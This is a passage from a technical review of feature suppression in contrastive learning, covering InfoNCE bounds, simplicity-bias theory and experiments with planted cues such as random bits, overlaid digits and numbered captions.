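where $I(x;x^+)$ is the mutual information of the two views, meaning how much one view reveals about the other. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization* (2025) attributes this reading of InfoNCE to Poole and colleagues (2019). The right-hand side can never exceed $\log K$. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) derives the bound in a form that makes the reason visible: the estimate compares the positive's exponentiated score with the average over all $K$ candidates, and the positive is itself one of the $K$, so the comparison can't come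 out above $K$ to 1.

The ceiling does no harm if the views share little information. In *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021), which applies InfoNCE to models from physics, the quantity of interest is at most a few bits. *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) also proves that, with the best possible scores, the bound becomes exact as $K$ grows. But SimCLR's largest batch offers 16,383 candidates, which puts the ceiling at 14 bits, and two crops of a photograph can easily share more than that. An encoder may well hold more information than the ceiling, but the excess does not lower the loss.

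### An example with a 10-bit cue

Suppose there are 1,024 candidates, so guessing gives a loss of $\log 1024=6.93$ nats. Each image is also stamped with a random 10-bit number, from 0 to 1,023, that is unrelated to the picture and appears in both views.

An encoder that reads only the number can reject every negative whose number differs from the anchor's. Each of the 1,023 negatives has the anchor's number with probability 1/1,024, so on average about one can't be rejected. If $N$ negatives share the anchor's number, the encoder minimizes its loss by dividing its probability equally among those negatives and the positive, which gives a loss of $\log(N+1)$. In about 37% of cases $N$ is 0 and the loss is zero, and in another 37% $N$ is 1 and the loss is 0.69. Averaged over all cases, the loss is about 0.57 nats.

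That encoder has removed 92% of the loss without looking at the picture. Everything else in the image, including the objects, their shapes and the background, can now lower the loss by at most 0.57 nats between them. The amount left over depends strongly on the size of the cue:

| Bits in the cue | Average number of negatives that share it | Loss using the cue alone (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 6.93 |
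| 5 | 32 | 3.48 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |

A 5-bit cue leaves half the loss for other features to remove, while a 20-bit cue leaves almost nothing. Adding candidates helps to some extent. With SimCLR's 16,383 candidates, the 10-bit cue leaves 16 negatives on average and a loss of about 2.8 nats. But each additional bit in the cue cancels the effect of doubling the batch, so restoring the incentive to learn other features when there is a 20-bit cue would take about a million candidates.

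The example allows the scores to differ by any amount, but unit-length vectors limit the difference to $2/\tau$. Whether a loss on a training curve is low therefore depends on the temperature. With 1,024 candidates and a temperature of 0.5, no encoder can get the average loss below about 4.9 nats. At a temperature of 0.1, the limit is about 0.05 nats.

### What gradient descent learns first

Many encoders may be optimal, but which one training produces isn't random. Neural networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple functions before complex ones, or instead of them. Researchers call this simplicity bias. "Simple" has several meanings in this literature, including small weights, few independent directions in the weight matrix and a short description.

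The order of learning matters because once the encoder learns an easy cue, the gradient for everything else shrinks, as it did for the weak cue beside a strong one. In InfoNCE, the gradient on the positive's vector is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the positive. With 1,024 candidates, $1-p$ is about 0.999 before training and averages about 0.0005 after the encoder has learned a 20-bit cue.

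Why the easy cue comes first is clearest in a linear encoder with a simpler loss, the spectral contrastive loss:

$$L_{\text{spec}}=-2\,\mathbb E\big[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb E\big[(f(x)\cdot f(x^-))^2\big].$$

At the start of training the weights are tiny, so the second term, which contains their fourth power, is negligible. The first term makes each feature's weight grow exponentially, at a rate proportional to the feature's covariance between the two views. If one feature has a covariance of 1 and another has 0.5, and both weights start at 0.001, the weaker feature's weight has only reached about 0.03 by the time the stronger one's reaches 1.

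Augmentations can influence which features are learned by changing these growth rates. In *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, Wen and Li (2021) studied why training needs augmentations. They used networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, and data that mixes useful sparse features, each present in only a few images, with unwanted dense features spread through all of them. According to the summary in *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026), suitable augmentations decouple the two kinds. The linear calculation suggests that if an augmentation scrambles the dense features separately in each view, their covariance between views drops and they grow more slowly. Sparse features that survive the augmentation keep their growth rate, so they grow faster than the dense ones. This result depends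 on the augmentations damaging the unwanted features more than the useful ones.

### Minimum-norm encoders

Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, worked out which features a simple solution drops. They use the spectral loss and a linear encoder, $f(x)=Wx+b$, with $p$ outputs. Each artificial image contains a class feature (dog or cat), a subclass feature (fluffy or not) and one irrelevant feature, such as a background of grass or forest, picked at random from $K-2$ possibilities. Augmentation replaces the noise and leaves all $K$ features unchanged.

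How easily a feature tells images apart depends on its variance. The class and subclass features have variances $\phi_1^2$ and $\phi_2^2$, where $\phi$ is the strength of the feature. An irrelevant feature appears in only one image out of $K-2$, so its variance is $\phi_k^2/(K-2)$. Xue and colleagues put these numbers in a list, together with a 1 for the constant part of the output. They proved that if $p\le K$ and the class variance is not among the $p$ largest numbers in the list, then, with high probability,

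- some encoder that minimises the loss has learned the class feature, but
- the minimising encoder with the smallest weights has not learned it at all.

For example, let $K=4$, with variances of 0.64 for the class, 1 for the subclass, and 0.9 and 0.8 for the two backgrounds. An encoder with four outputs can represent the constant, the subclass and both backgrounds. The smallest-weight encoder distinguishes grass from forest and fluffy from smooth, but not dogs from cats. A fifth output would be enough to represent the class as well.

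Another encoder with only four outputs reaches the same loss and does encode the class. In a companion proof for training with class labels, Xue and colleagues attribute such freedom to the data having far more input dimensions than training images. The encoder can therefore have weights in directions along which the training images don't vary. Those weights don't change the training loss, but they do affect the outputs for new images. An encoder that learns the class this way is mathematically possible, but nobody would expect ordinary training to produce it.

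In simulations, gradient descent behaved as expected from the smallest-weight solution. Xue and colleagues set the class variance to 0.64 and gradually increased the variance of one irrelevant feature. The encoder lost the class feature once the irrelevant feature's variance passed 0.64, and at exactly 0.64 it could either keep or lose it.

More outputs don't always help. In another theorem, there are so many possible backgrounds that every training image has its own, and augmentation slightly disturbs the class feature but preserves the background. The smallest-weight encoder then drops the class feature however many outputs it has. Much like the stamped number in the 10-bit example, the background is unique to each image and more stable between views than the class feature.

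These theorems describe smallest-weight solutions, and Xue and colleagues only conjecture that gradient descent finds them. They note that minimising this type of loss amounts to factorising a matrix, and that researchers still disagree about whether gradient descent then prefers small weights or low rank. The theorems also assume a linear encoder and a loss other than InfoNCE. Xue and colleagues mention earlier work by Tianhong Li and others (2020) that attributed suppression to local minima, where training gets stuck before it reaches the lowest loss. The theorems rule out that explanation in this setting, because the encoder that lacks the class feature is at the global minimum.

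Features can also disappear after the encoder has learned them. Xue and colleagues observed this in supervised contrastive training, where the positives are different images of the same labelled class. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on 20 broad classes of the CIFAR-100 photographs and tested whether a linear readout could distinguish the 100 finer classes. Accuracy on the fine classes rose for about 200 epochs and then fell to a low value, while accuracy on the broad classes never dropped. In their linear model, the early weights align with the direction in which the class centres vary most. The subclass feature can be part of that direction, in which case the encoder learns it early and loses it later because the loss is lower without it. The result depends on class labels, which SimCLR doesn't use, so it doesn't show that SimCLR encoders forget features.

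### One sound out of two

*Whence the Voice?* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar preference in a larger system. The researchers trained a network to find the part of a picture that a sound comes from by matching soundtracks with image regions. For the test, they put two video frames side by side and mixed their soundtracks, so the correct answer has two locations, one in each half.

The network usually marked only one source. A source counted as found when the marked area and the true area overlapped by at least 0.3 (the area they share divided by the area they cover together). By this measure, the network found the better-matched source in 61.7% of cases and the other in 3.6%. Part of this gap arises because Hu and colleagues called whichever source had the higher overlap the dominant one. This labeling can't explain the whole gap, because a network that marked two equally large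 sources perfectly would score 0.5 on each, and both would count as found.

Hu and colleagues attribute the result to simplicity bias and adapt the analysis of Xue and colleagues to explain it. But their proof relies on an unusual feature of their loss, which treats image regions above a similarity threshold as positives. Suppose one source starts slightly ahead and the threshold falls between the two. The gradient then strengthens the network's response to the leading source and leaves the other almost unchanged, so the gap widens. The proof does not explain where the initial lead comes from, and InfoNCE has no such threshold. The image encoder was also pretrained and frozen, so only the audio side was learning. The experiment is good evidence that contrastive training can settle on one of two valid correspondences, but weaker evidence about the cause. Hu and colleagues use the effect in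 a second stage of training, which takes the source that the network found and looks for the other one outside it.

### Related results from supervised learning

Two other papers from 2026 analyse the same competition between easy and hard features in supervised learning, where the model predicts a label. Neither covers contrastive losses, so they are relevant here only by analogy.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a small ReLU network trained on a label that depends on whether two of its inputs differ. Neither input predicts the label alone, which makes the rule fairly hard to learn. A third input, the shortcut, almost always agrees with the label. They proved that the network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. The network's confident answers then shrink the gradient, and the true rule stays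 suppressed. Given as much data as it would need to learn the rule without the shortcut, the network ends up almost always right when the shortcut agrees with the label and almost always wrong when it doesn't. The proof requires these exceptions to become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed share of exceptions, they report preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the rule while still using the shortcut.

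In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as an attempt to describe the data in as few bits as possible. The total includes a fixed number of bits to describe the model, plus bits for whatever the model fails to predict in each example. If a better feature takes 1,000 extra bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per example, it shortens the total only after 10,000 examples, and before that the shortcut gives the shorter description. On images of coloured digits, neural networks switched features in the order this theory predicts. More data can also lead a model to adopt a complex but unreliable cue, because with enough examples the cue can save more bits than it takes to describe.

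If the same accounting held for contrastive training, the leftover loss in the 10-bit example would determine how much data a feature needs. With a 10-bit cue, the rest of the image can reduce the loss by at most 0.83 bits per example, so a feature that takes 1,000 bits to describe would need at least about 1,200 examples to save more bits than it takes. With a 20-bit cue, it would need at least about a million.

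### Theorems that say the features are all there

There is also a well-known result on the other side. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved that contrastive learning can recover all the factors that generated the data. In the version that Zaliaduonis and colleagues restate, the factors of an image form a single point $z$, uniform on a sphere, and a reversible process turns $z$ into the image. The positive comes from a nearby point $\tilde z$ with density

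$$p(\tilde z\mid z)\propto e^{\kappa\, z\cdot\tilde z},$$

which is roughly a bell curve on the sphere, narrower for larger $\kappa$. The encoder's output has the same dimension as $z$, and the number of negatives is unlimited.

The encoder maps the image made from $z$ to $h(z)$. Its similarity scores define a distribution over the positive, $q_h(\tilde z\mid z)\propto e^{h(z)\cdot h(\tilde z)/\tau}$. In the limit, the InfoNCE loss is the cross-entropy between $p$ and $q_h$ plus a constant, so it is lowest when $q_h=p$. With $\kappa=1/\tau$, that requires $h(z)\cdot h(\tilde z)=z\cdot\tilde z$ for almost every pair of points. A map that preserves all these products can only rotate or reflect the sphere. An encoder that minimizes the loss therefore recovers every factor, up to a choice of axes, and a linear readout can find any of them.

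Both this theorem and Proposition 1 are correct, but they make different assumptions about what the two views share. In Proposition 1 the views have identical features, so any one feature is enough to find the match. In the recovery theorem every factor shifts a little between views, so no single factor identifies the match with certainty, and each adds evidence that the others lack. In the stamped-number example, replacing the positive's copy of the number with a random one half the time raises the best loss from the number alone from 0.57 to about 4.3 nats, so learning the rest of the picture can again lower the loss substantially.

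The other difference is that the encoder's output in Proposition 1 has room for only one of several features, while in the recovery theorem it has room for all of them. Xue and colleagues' theorem about the number of outputs covers the cases in between.

Zaliaduonis and colleagues examined what happens to the recovery theorem when some factors don't vary between views. Their diversity condition requires that, for almost any anchor, the positive can fall in any region of the sphere where images exist. If the views keep some factors $u$ fixed and vary only the others, $v$, the condition fails, and they proved that an encoder that recovers the factors faithfully is no longer optimal. An encoder that shrinks $v$ slightly relative to $u$ has a lower loss. Matching views always agree on $u$, so giving $u$ a larger share of the output brings them closer together and, to a first approximation, does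 not reduce uniformity.

Whether this distortion is harmful depends on what $u$ is. It should help with recognising animals if the fixed factor is the kind of animal and the varying factors are position and lighting, but it favours the shortcut if the fixed factor is a colour cast or a stamped number.

They tested this with points on a sphere, which have three coordinates to recover, and used five ways of turning the points into data. When all the coordinates varied between views, a general-purpose network recovered them almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance that a linear fit explains) of at least 0.99. When one coordinate was held fixed, $R^2$ fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of the five ways. For the fifth, it averaged 0.72 but differed widely between runs. An encoder that cleanly recorded only the fixed coordinate would have scored about 0.33. The low scores therefore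 suggest that the network scrambled the information as well as losing some, although a linear measure cannot distinguish scrambled information from lost information.

They also tried drawing the negatives from points with the same fixed coordinate as the anchor, as in Proposition 2. $R^2$ was then between 0.60 and 0.65 for all five, much higher than before for four of them and somewhat lower for the one that had averaged 0.72. An encoder that recovered the two varying coordinates and lost the fixed one would get a similar value, 0.67, so the result looks much like the suppression that Robinson and colleagues predict. But the theory doesn't imply suppression here, because Zaliaduonis and colleagues proved that encoders that keep all three coordinates are also optimal for this version of the loss. Proposition 2 requires that the remaining features can fill the whole output sphere by themselves,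 and when one coordinate of a point is fixed, the other two only trace a circle.

### Where the architecture comes in

The results on InfoNCE's minimum all allow the encoder to be any function, but real networks are much more restricted. Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, used simple experiments and constructed examples to argue that any explanation of contrastive learning must account for these restrictions. This follows from Proposition 1, because when two encoders have the same loss but different features, the loss and the augmentations aren't enough to predict which will do better on a later task. Which encoder is learned must then depend on the architecture and the training procedure. Saunshi and colleagues proved a guarantee that accounts for the architecture only for linear representations, and they describe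 explaining the behaviour of even simple networks on their artificial data as an open problem.

HaoChen and Ma (2022) proved a version of this argument in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*. When the data can be grouped in many ways, an encoder of limited capacity recovers the groupings that suit its architecture and ignores many of the others. This also helps explain how an encoder can be useful with far fewer outputs than there are groups in the data.

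Zaliaduonis and colleagues found that the right architecture made up for poor views in their experiments. With one coordinate fixed, encoders designed to undo the process that generated the data reached an $R^2$ of at least 0.88 without changing the loss. Designing such an encoder requires knowing that process, which is unknown for photographs. The researchers also compared three networks of about the same size on real images from CIFAR-10. A convolutional network, which has built-in assumptions about how neighbouring pixels relate, beat a vision transformer, and both beat a plain network without such assumptions. The gap was widest with the weakest augmentations. These scores are readout accuracies for object classes, so they don't measure whether the encoder recovered all the factors.

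An architecture that suits natural images can also make a shortcut easier to learn. Colour is easy to decode from an untrained image encoder, so a restricted network may learn the colour shortcut sooner than an unrestricted one.

The optimistic and pessimistic theorems therefore depend on whether any cue passes unchanged into both views and is fine enough to identify the image, whether the output has room for the other features as well, and which of the remaining solutions the network and its optimiser reach. The recovery theorem assumes that no such cue exists, that the output has enough room, and that training finds the global minimum. Ordinary augmentations don't satisfy these assumptions, since cropping and recolouring a photograph of a dog never produces a cat, and Zaliaduonis and colleagues accept that real pipelines rarely meet their diversity condition. Proposition 1 doesn't describe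 ordinary training either, because it assumes an unrestricted encoder and features that each identify an image alone. Most real encoders fall between these two cases, where neither theorem predicts which features will survive.

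## Experiments that add a known shortcut to the data

When theory can't predict which features an encoder will keep, researchers can test it by experiment. This is hard with ordinary photographs, because nobody knows how much information their colours or backgrounds carry, or what the encoder would have learned without them. Several teams have therefore added a known cue by putting the same mark on both members of each matching pair. They then train the encoder and measure how much it has learned about the original content.

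The added mark is usually random, so it carries no information about what the picture shows, and an encoder that has learned only the mark will do badly on any test of the picture's content. The cleanest approach is to remove the mark before testing. Some experiments leave it in, which also works when the test is to classify objects, because a random mark can't help identify them.

A low score is evidence of a shortcut only if the mark hasn't made the picture harder to see. To check this, researchers train another network on the same marked images with a task that gives it no reason to use the mark, such as predicting object labels. If that network still recognises the objects, the marked images contained enough information to do so. The score of an untrained network serves as the lower reference point.

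### Digits on photographs

Chen, Luo and Li (2020) believed their paper, *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, was the first to study feature suppression systematically. For their DigitOnImageNet dataset, they overlaid ImageNet photographs with handwritten MNIST digits, copying one digit to nine fixed positions in each photograph. They added the digits before the usual cropping and recolouring, so the digits went through the same distortions as the photograph.

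The researchers controlled the strength of the cue by changing the number of distinct digit images in the training set. If every photograph carries the same digit image, the digit doesn't help the encoder find the match. With 1,000 distinct images, an encoder that recognises each one can reject about 99.9% of the negatives.

As the number of distinct digits rose, a linear readout identified the digits more accurately and the ImageNet classes much less accurately. A network trained on the same images with object labels was about equally accurate regardless of the number of digits, so the digits were not hiding the objects. Changing the batch size or the depth of the projection head barely affected the trade-off.

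The fall in object accuracy is better evidence of competition than the rise in digit accuracy. The test images could contain any MNIST digit, so an encoder trained on only a few was tested mostly on handwriting it had never seen. Training on more distinct digits would probably have improved digit accuracy even without a photograph behind them.

### A large digit beside a small one

In the MultiDigits experiment, Chen and colleagues used two features of the same kind by placing two MNIST digits on a blank canvas 112 pixels wide. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. They trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR, with random cropping and resizing as the only augmentations, and then tested linear readout of each digit on canvases that held only that digit.

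The table gives readout accuracy in per cent, with a temperature of 0.2 for SimCLR.

| Width of the second digit (pixels) | Second digit, SimCLR | 20-pixel digit, SimCLR | 20-pixel digit, trained with labels | 20-pixel digit, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 99.1 | 16.5 |
| 40 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 99.2 | 16.6 |
| 50 | 99.0 | 87.5 | 99.2 | 16.6 |
| 60 | 99.1 | 24.9 | 99.1 | 16.6 |
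| 80 | 99.4 | 20.3 | 99.0 | 16.5 |

Most of the decline happens between 50 and 60 pixels, as the second digit grows from about six to nine times the area of the first. At 80 pixels, the SimCLR-trained encoder is barely better than a network with random weights at classifying the small digit. At a temperature of 0.05, the decline starts at a larger second-digit size, but accuracy still falls to 39.9%.

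SimCLR's encoder could handle many objects as long as none of them dominated, so crowding alone doesn't explain this. In a separate test with up to 16 digits of equal size on the canvas, its readout accuracy never fell below 96%.

Cropping probably contributes to the effect. A random crop is more likely to miss a small digit than a large one, so two views are more likely to share the large digit. The small digit was still a usable cue, since the encoder learned it almost perfectly when both digits were small. In a theorem by Xue and colleagues, a background displaces the class feature for a similar reason.

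### A few random bits

RandBit is nearly a real version of the stamped-number example. Chen and colleagues added channels to each image's usual red, green and blue. Each new channel held one random bit, repeated at every pixel. The augmentations changed only the colour channels, so both views of an image had the same bits.

A few shortcut bits were enough to ruin the encoder's features. On MNIST, readout accuracy dropped quickly as the team added bits. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits reduced it to the level expected of an encoder that ignores the picture, and results on ImageNet were similar. Neither larger batches nor a memory of negatives from earlier batches prevented this. Losses that spread the encoder's outputs over a cube or a normal distribution instead of a sphere didn't help either.

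Their explanation is that the part of the loss that spreads the outputs apart cannot improve further once a few bits are available. To test this, they trained a network with that part alone, on images that contained only random bits. The loss soon stopped improving as they added bits, and using more bits required exponentially larger batches. They estimated that 30 bits would require a batch of over a billion images. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which each additional bit cancelled the effect of doubling the batch.

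They ran the same MNIST test on a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses each image into a short code and then reconstructs it. With the same model size, the extra bits did much less damage, probably because the autoencoder's loss measures errors in the reconstructed image. Random bits don't help the model redraw a handwritten digit, so it has to encode the digit whether or not the bits are there.

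That result may not carry over fully to photographs. An MNIST image contains little besides the digit, so reconstructing the image and recording the digit are nearly the same task. A photograph also contains grass, sky and shadows, and an autoencoder could use most of its code to represent those.

Suppression doesn't seem to depend on negatives. In preliminary experiments, Chen and colleagues also found it in Bootstrap Your Own Latent, a method by Grill and colleagues that trains on matching views without negatives. They expected the same from clustering-based methods but left testing this for later work.

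### Lower loss and worse features

Besides proving Proposition 1, Robinson and colleagues examined whether encoders with lower loss have worse features in practice. Wang and Isola had reported that encoders with lower loss generally do better on downstream tasks.

One of their datasets, Trifeature, was made by Hermann and Lampinen and has 100,000 images of simple coloured shapes. The images cover every combination of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. For this dataset, the researchers switched off random recolouring because it would have damaged the colour cue. To make each image in the other dataset, STL-digits, they pasted nine copies of an MNIST digit over a photograph from STL10, which has ten classes of objects.

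They trained 33 encoders on Trifeature and 7 on STL-digits, all with SimCLR but with different settings. For each dataset, they calculated the correlation between InfoNCE loss and linear readout error. On Trifeature, encoders with lower loss were better at colour but worse at shape and texture. On STL-digits, encoders with lower loss were better at digits but worse at the STL10 objects, and the errors for digits and objects had a strong negative correlation. With the settings that made matching easiest, readout accuracy for objects was lower after training than before.

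Colour can matter this much, even though ten colours amount to only 3.3 bits, partly because of the temperature. Robinson and colleagues computed every loss at a temperature of 0.5, with batches that give 1,023 candidates. As in the earlier example, the loss can then fall only from 6.9 nats to about 4.9. An encoder that recorded only colour, with its ten vectors as far apart as possible, would reach about 5.3, achieving roughly four-fifths of the possible reduction. Shape alone would achieve just as much, but colour is easier to learn.

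The correlations are good evidence that a low loss is a poor guide for choosing between temperatures or levels of negative hardness, but they do not establish that a single encoder gets worse at shape as its own loss falls. The encoders differed in both settings, which affect the features learned. An encoder trained at another temperature, or with harder negatives, was minimising a different loss from the one used for the comparison. The STL-digits correlations also rest on only seven encoders, one for each setting.

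### Matching numbers on images and captions

Bleeker and colleagues adapted the design to models that match images with captions. They gave each image a six-digit number, drew it across the top of the image with MNIST digits, and appended it to all the image's captions. One caption described a batter in a baseball game and ended with "1 0 1 9 9 2". They picked a new MNIST example of each digit every time, so the encoder had to learn to recognise the digits rather than memorise particular strokes.

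The experiments used CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million image-caption pairs and was then fine-tuned, and VSE++, a smaller model trained from scratch with InfoNCE. Both were trained on Flickr30k and MS-COCO, two collections of photographs with five captions per photograph.

The models were tested on retrieval, which means ranking all the captions for a given image and all the images for a given caption. The recall sum adds up the percentage of queries with a correct match in the top 1, top 5 and top 10, in both directions, so the maximum is 600. All the scores below come from test data without the added numbers. The last column shows the recall sum calculated for random rankings on the standard test sets, which have 1,000 images for Flickr30k and 5,000 for MS-COCO.

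| Dataset and model | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k, CLIP | 543.5 | 436.2 | 3.2 |
| Flickr30k, VSE++ | 409.0 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| MS-COCO, CLIP | 447.5 | 149.4 | 0.6 |
| MS-COCO, VSE++ | 363.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Both models scored perfectly when the numbers were present at test time. Without them, VSE++ did no better than chance. CLIP kept some of its ability but scored lower than before fine-tuning, so the training had made existing features less usable. CLIP lost much more on MS-COCO than on Flickr30k. MS-COCO has about four times as many images, and fine-tuning made five passes over each dataset, so training on MS-COCO probably gave CLIP more opportunity to overwrite its earlier features.

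The large losses occur only when the numbers link an image to its caption. Bleeker and colleagues tested this by training models with numbers on only the images or only the captions. The numbers could still cover part of the image or interfere with the caption encoder, but they could not help to find a match. When these models were tested without numbers, CLIP's scores did not drop. VSE++ lost a little when the numbers had been on the captions, mainly on MS-COCO.

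They also varied the amount of information in the number by drawing it at random from a range of about $2^n$ values. As $n$ grew, scores without the numbers fell and scores with them rose. At $n=0$ every pair had the same number, and CLIP performed as if there were no numbers. Scores depended on the number of bits as they did in RandBit, but here the encoders had to learn to extract the cue.

Bleeker and colleagues conclude that VSE++ learned nothing except the numbers, which goes slightly beyond what they measured. Retrieval compares the image and caption vectors directly, and an encoder that relies on a number may produce an arbitrary vector when the number is missing. That vector could still contain some information about the picture, which a linear readout might find. Even if it did, the model's retrieval results would be just as poor.

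### Artificial and natural cues

Most of these added cues are more reliable than natural ones. The RandBit bits are not augmented, and Bleeker and colleagues added their numbers after augmentation, so both members of a pair always carry an intact cue. The colours of a photograph differ somewhat between crops, so other features can still help to match the pair. DigitOnImageNet is more realistic because its digits were cropped and recoloured, but suppression of other features was still strong.

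Unlike most natural cues, an added cue is also unrelated to the content of the image. An encoder that matches photographs by their backgrounds can still tell many farm animals from fish, but a random number is useless for every later task. The experiments with random marks therefore probably exaggerate the harm a typical shortcut does. MultiDigits avoids this problem because a large digit beside a small one is fairly similar to a photograph with a car in front and a bicycle behind.

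Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many of their images are not fully realistic, and say that competing features are very hard to control in large, realistic collections. Bleeker and colleagues note that they tested only two models, one loss and two datasets. They also wanted to know whether contrastive training captures details that only one of an image's captions mentions, such as the colour of a car. Their experiment can't show this because all five captions of an image carry the same number. They suggest giving each caption its own number in future work.

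Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, simulated data designed to induce suppression and used it to compare SimCLR with their own loss. They define suppression much more broadly than Robinson and colleagues, who require a feature to be lost completely. Wu, Chen and colleagues choose a list of features in advance, and count an encoder as suppressing features if linear readout of any feature on the list is less than perfect, even if the output records that feature in a non-linear form. Most of the accuracies in the experiments above would count as suppression under this definition but not under that of Robinson and colleagues.

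*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) overlays CIFAR-10 photographs with textures that indicate the object class, then trains classifiers on frozen features from existing encoders. Only the classifier learns from the marked images, so the results don't concern contrastive training, and the paper makes no claim about natural shortcuts in CIFAR-10. But the set-up illustrates how a linear readout can itself learn a shortcut if a cue correlates with the labels. DigitOnImageNet and RandBit prevent this by assigning the cue at random.

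*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (Tonmoy, 2026) provides evidence from a case where nobody planted a cue. Tonmoy trained an audio encoder to match recordings with text, then added a lot of spoken words and read speech to the training data. The encoder's accuracy rose from 13.3% to 89.4% on keywords but fell from 34.8% to 21.1% on speakers' emotions. The encoder could match a recording to its text from the words alone, without representing the tone of voice.

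Tonmoy next fine-tuned the model on 29,428 recordings whose captions did name an emotion or a vocal sound such as laughter. Emotion accuracy hardly changed. The captions also mentioned ducks, trains or rain, which were enough to tell the recordings apart. Tonmoy then kept the same audio but changed the captions so that only emotion separated them, and emotion accuracy rose by 8.9 points, averaged over three runs. Grouping recordings of similar scenes to make the negatives more alike had no such effect.

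The 8.9-point gain is not very surprising, because captions that differ only in emotion work much like emotion labels. It is more informative that the encoder didn't learn emotion from the original captions, even though they described it. This is what one would expect from the experiments with planted cues, though it comes from a single audio model. Tonmoy also measured emotion by comparing each recording's vector with the vectors of the class names. As with the image-caption models, a linear readout might have found information that this comparison missed.

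## Cues that matching pairs share by accident

Contrastive training usually forms matching pairs from two pieces of one source, such as a photograph, a sentence or a recording. The pieces share the content the designer cares about, but they also share traces of their origin, such as the lighting or the microphone. Random negatives come from other sources and mostly lack those traces. The encoder can therefore identify the positive by its origin, much as it did with the random numbers experimenters added on purpose.

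An accidental cue stops identifying the positive once negatives share it with the anchor as often as positives do. Designers can achieve this by changing the positives so they share the cue less often, or by choosing negatives that share it more often.

### Colour in photographs

Chen and colleagues supported their conjecture about colour in SimCLR by plotting histograms of pixel intensity for several crops from two photographs. Before random recolouring, but not after it, one could tell from a crop's histogram which photograph it came from.

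They also trained encoders with each augmentation alone and with pairs of augmentations. No single augmentation gave good features, even though the model could pick out the positive almost perfectly. Combining augmentations made the matching task harder and the features much better, and cropping with recolouring worked especially well.

Chen and colleagues tested whether recolouring helps image networks in general by varying its strength for SimCLR and for a network trained on object labels. Going from one-eighth strength to full strength raised SimCLR's readout accuracy on ImageNet from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered the labelled network's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%. This is what one would expect if recolouring helps SimCLR by making colour less useful as a shortcut, since a network trained on labels gains little from matching colours.

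When Grill and colleagues removed only the colour changes from the full recipe, the accuracy of their copy of SimCLR fell from 67.9% to 45.7%. The recipe changes colour by shifting the colours at random and by turning some crops grey, and either one alone prevented most of the loss. Accuracy was 63.7% without the random shifts and 61.9% without the grey crops.

The method in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, which has no negatives, lost less without either, going from 72.5% to 63.4%, so it seems to depend less on colour but isn't immune. *Towards Efficient and Effective Self-Supervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2022) also trained this method to predict how far an image had been rotated. On CIFAR-10, the original method lost 3.4 points without the random colour shifts, while the version with rotation lost only 0.61. Rotating a photograph doesn't change its colours, so a colour histogram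 doesn't help predict the rotation.

None of these experiments measured what the encoders used in place of object shape. In the Trifeature results, encoders with lower loss were better at colour and worse at shape, which makes the colour conjecture much more convincing.

SimCLR's encoder introduced another shared trace through batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values by their mean and variance over a batch. When training runs on many processors, each one normally computes these statistics from its own share of the batch. Both crops of a photograph go to the same processor and share its statistics, while most negatives are on other processors. Chen and colleagues warned that a model can use this leak to match crops without improving its features. They removed it by computing the statistics over all processors. Other teams shuffled the examples between processors or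 used a kind of normalisation that doesn't depend on the batch.

### Length in sentences

SimCSE, a method for training sentence encoders that Gao and colleagues published in 2021, makes each matching pair from a single sentence. It passes the sentence through the language model BERT twice, with a different random part of the network switched off each time. The two inputs in a matching pair therefore always have the same length, while most negatives have a different length. BERT marks the position of every word, which makes length easy to detect.

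Wu, Gao and colleagues (2021) suspected in *ESimCSE* that SimCSE therefore overrates the similarity of sentences of similar length. They split each of seven sets of human-rated sentence pairs by whether the two lengths differed by more than three, then compared the model's similarity scores with the human ratings. The average difference between scores and ratings was 18.18 for pairs of similar length and 16.34 for the others.

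That average gap of 1.84 points is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on two of the seven collections, which have gaps of more than 7 points. Without them, the average would be slightly negative. A third collection has a gap of almost 5 points in the opposite direction, and the other four have small gaps. Pairs of similar length may also differ from other pairs in ways unrelated to length.

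The paper's fix is to repeat a few randomly chosen words, or pieces of words, in one copy of the sentence. This makes the copy longer but mostly keeps its meaning, whereas deleting or inserting random words can change the meaning completely. On the development set of one collection, repetition raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 82.45 to 84.09 (on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement).

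Wu and colleagues also made a change unrelated to length, storing vectors from earlier batches to use as extra negatives. This change alone raised the score to 83.98, and the two changes together raised it to 84.85. Averaged over all seven test collections, the combination improved the score by 2.02 points with the smaller BERT model, but by only 0.55 with a large RoBERTa-family model.

With both changes, the average gap between the length groups shrank from 1.84 to 0.71 points. But the differences from the human ratings grew in both groups, to 22.38 and 21.67. The gaps in the two worst collections are still 4.8 and 7.0 points. The average is low largely because four of the seven collections now have a gap in the opposite direction.

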